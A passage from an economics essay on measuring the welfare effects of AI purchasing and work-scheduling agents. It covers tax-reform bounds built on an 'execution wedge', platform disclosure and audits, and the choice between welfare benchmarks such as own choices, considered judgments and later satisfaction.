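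An experiment that randomly gives agents to some people and not others can miss effects on the whole market. Guo and colleagues argue that an evaluation should consider whether the gains remain after firms adjust their prices. If agents lead hotels to charge everyone $5 more, comparing travellers who have agents with those who don't won't detect the increase, because both groups pay it. A platform could instead introduce agents in some cities and not others, but it would then be comparing a few dozen cities rather than thousands of people.

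### When bounds are enough

A government may not need to know exactly how far agents depart from workers' interests. Suppose it raises the tax rate on earnings in a narrow band, so that everyone above the band owes another dollar. Three people in ten are above it, and the government values a dollar in their hands at half a dollar of public money, so the transfer is worth 15 cents per head of the population. Workers in the band respond by cutting their earnings by 50 cents per head of the population. At a 20% tax rate, the government loses 10 cents per head in revenue. If workers chose their own hours, the small change in hours would hardly affect their welfare, and the reform would gain 5 cents per head.

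With agents, the government also has to consider the execution wedge, the worker's gain or loss from earning slightly more. Let *w* be the average wedge per dollar earned, with more weight on workers who respond more, and count a dollar to these workers as equal to a dollar of public money. If *A* is the value of the transfer, *t* the tax rate and *R* the fall in earnings, the gain is

*A* − (*t* + *w*) · *R*,

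or 0.05 − 0.5*w* in the example. The reform breaks even when *w* is 0.1. If the government knows only that *w* is between *L* and *U*, then

*A* − (*t* + *U*) · *R* ≤ gain ≤ *A* − (*t* + *L*) · *R*.

The bounds settle whether the reform helps if they are both below the break-even wedge or both above it.

Surveys can supply such bounds. Suppose a worker earns $25 an hour and keeps $20. She would give up her last hour of work if doing so cost her $20 in take-home pay, but not if it cost her $26. The burden of that hour is therefore between $20 and $26, and her wedge is between −$6 and zero per hour, or between −0.24 and zero per dollar earned. If these bounds hold for everyone who responds to the tax, the reform gains between 5 and 17 cents per head.

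Suppose some of the workers who respond would like more hours, and their wedges could be as high as 0.2. The reform could then lose 5 cents or gain 17, so we can't tell whether it helps. Better information about who responds might settle the question. If workers who want more hours account for less than half of the fall in earnings, the average wedge must be below 0.1 and the reform helps.

These bounds apply only to a small change from the current tax schedule, and only if agents keep following the same rules. Zhang and colleagues point out that a platform might steer workers differently once their take-home pay changes.

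Zhang and colleagues also suggest judging any disclosure by how much it narrows the bounds. A platform could report which objectives its agent pursues, publish figures on how its recommendations change with pay or fatigue, or let auditors inspect its logs. A few well-chosen statistics may be more useful than a long technical report. Access to logs can reveal the most about individual decisions, but it exposes more private information and costs more to enforce.

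### Which answer counts as the truth?

All these corrections need a benchmark for the principal's welfare. The kettle example uses the principal's own choices, so the $8 error is the difference between the agent's valuation and the valuation those choices imply. The analyst could instead use the choices principals make after careful thought, or their satisfaction a few months later.

Suppose agents overvalue the kettle by $8 measured against people's own choices, by $3 measured against their considered judgments, and by $14 measured against what people would have paid if they had known how much they would enjoy it. The corrected means are $42, $47 and $36. If everyone bought the kettle for $40, the average person would gain $2, gain $7 or lose $4, depending on the measure. A larger sample would make each figure more precise but would not bring the three closer together.

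People's own choices are the easiest benchmark to express in dollars, but they can make a good agent look bad when it knows more than its principal, as with the hotel that had soundproofed its rooms. The analyst can tell the traveller about the soundproofing before she chooses, but then has to decide how much more to explain and how long to let her think. The more information and time she gets, the closer the benchmark comes to her considered judgment.

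Considered judgments can depend on how researchers get people to reflect. Nielsen and Rehbeck first explained rules to their subjects in abstract terms, then showed them where their own choices broke rules they had endorsed, and many subjects revised those choices. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that this method and the main alternative both involve some "education" or "preaching". Some subjects may have corrected a mistake, while others may have gone along with what seemed to be the right answer. An analyst who explained the rules differently might get different revisions, and so a different estimate of the agents' error.

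People's later satisfaction with their choices can reveal mistakes they would make even after careful thought. *Ecological Engineering*, an essay on how people's surroundings shape their choices, argues that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy, and that they pursue income more than its effect on happiness justifies. Calibrating an agent to such a person's choices would hide the mistake.

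But satisfaction is hard to convert into dollars, and people can't easily judge an agent by deals they never saw, as Project Deal suggested. Also, not everyone wants to be as happy as possible. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports that 97% of people in a cross-cultural study wanted to be happy rather than unhappy, but their ideal level of happiness varied and was highest in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A worker who takes extra shifts to support her mother may be tired and dissatisfied and still want her agent to book them.

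This objection is serious, but it doesn't invalidate every correction. If the kettle costs $30, the average person gains under all three benchmarks. An agent that pays $100 for a room on sale at $94, or buys someone a snowboard he already owns, makes a mistake under all three. An analyst can therefore calculate the result under each benchmark, much as she would with bounds on the wedge, and see whether the sign changes.

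If it does, someone has to choose a benchmark, preferably before seeing the results, or a platform could pick whichever one made its agent look best. For a kettle or a hotel room, informed choices at real prices seem a sensible default, since people know roughly what they are getting and have a reason to choose carefully. Later experience probably deserves more weight for working hours. A worker might want more hours in January and by March wish she had worked fewer. Her wedge would be positive by the first answer and negative by the second, and if enough workers were like her, the tax reform could look harmful by the January answers and helpful by the March ones.
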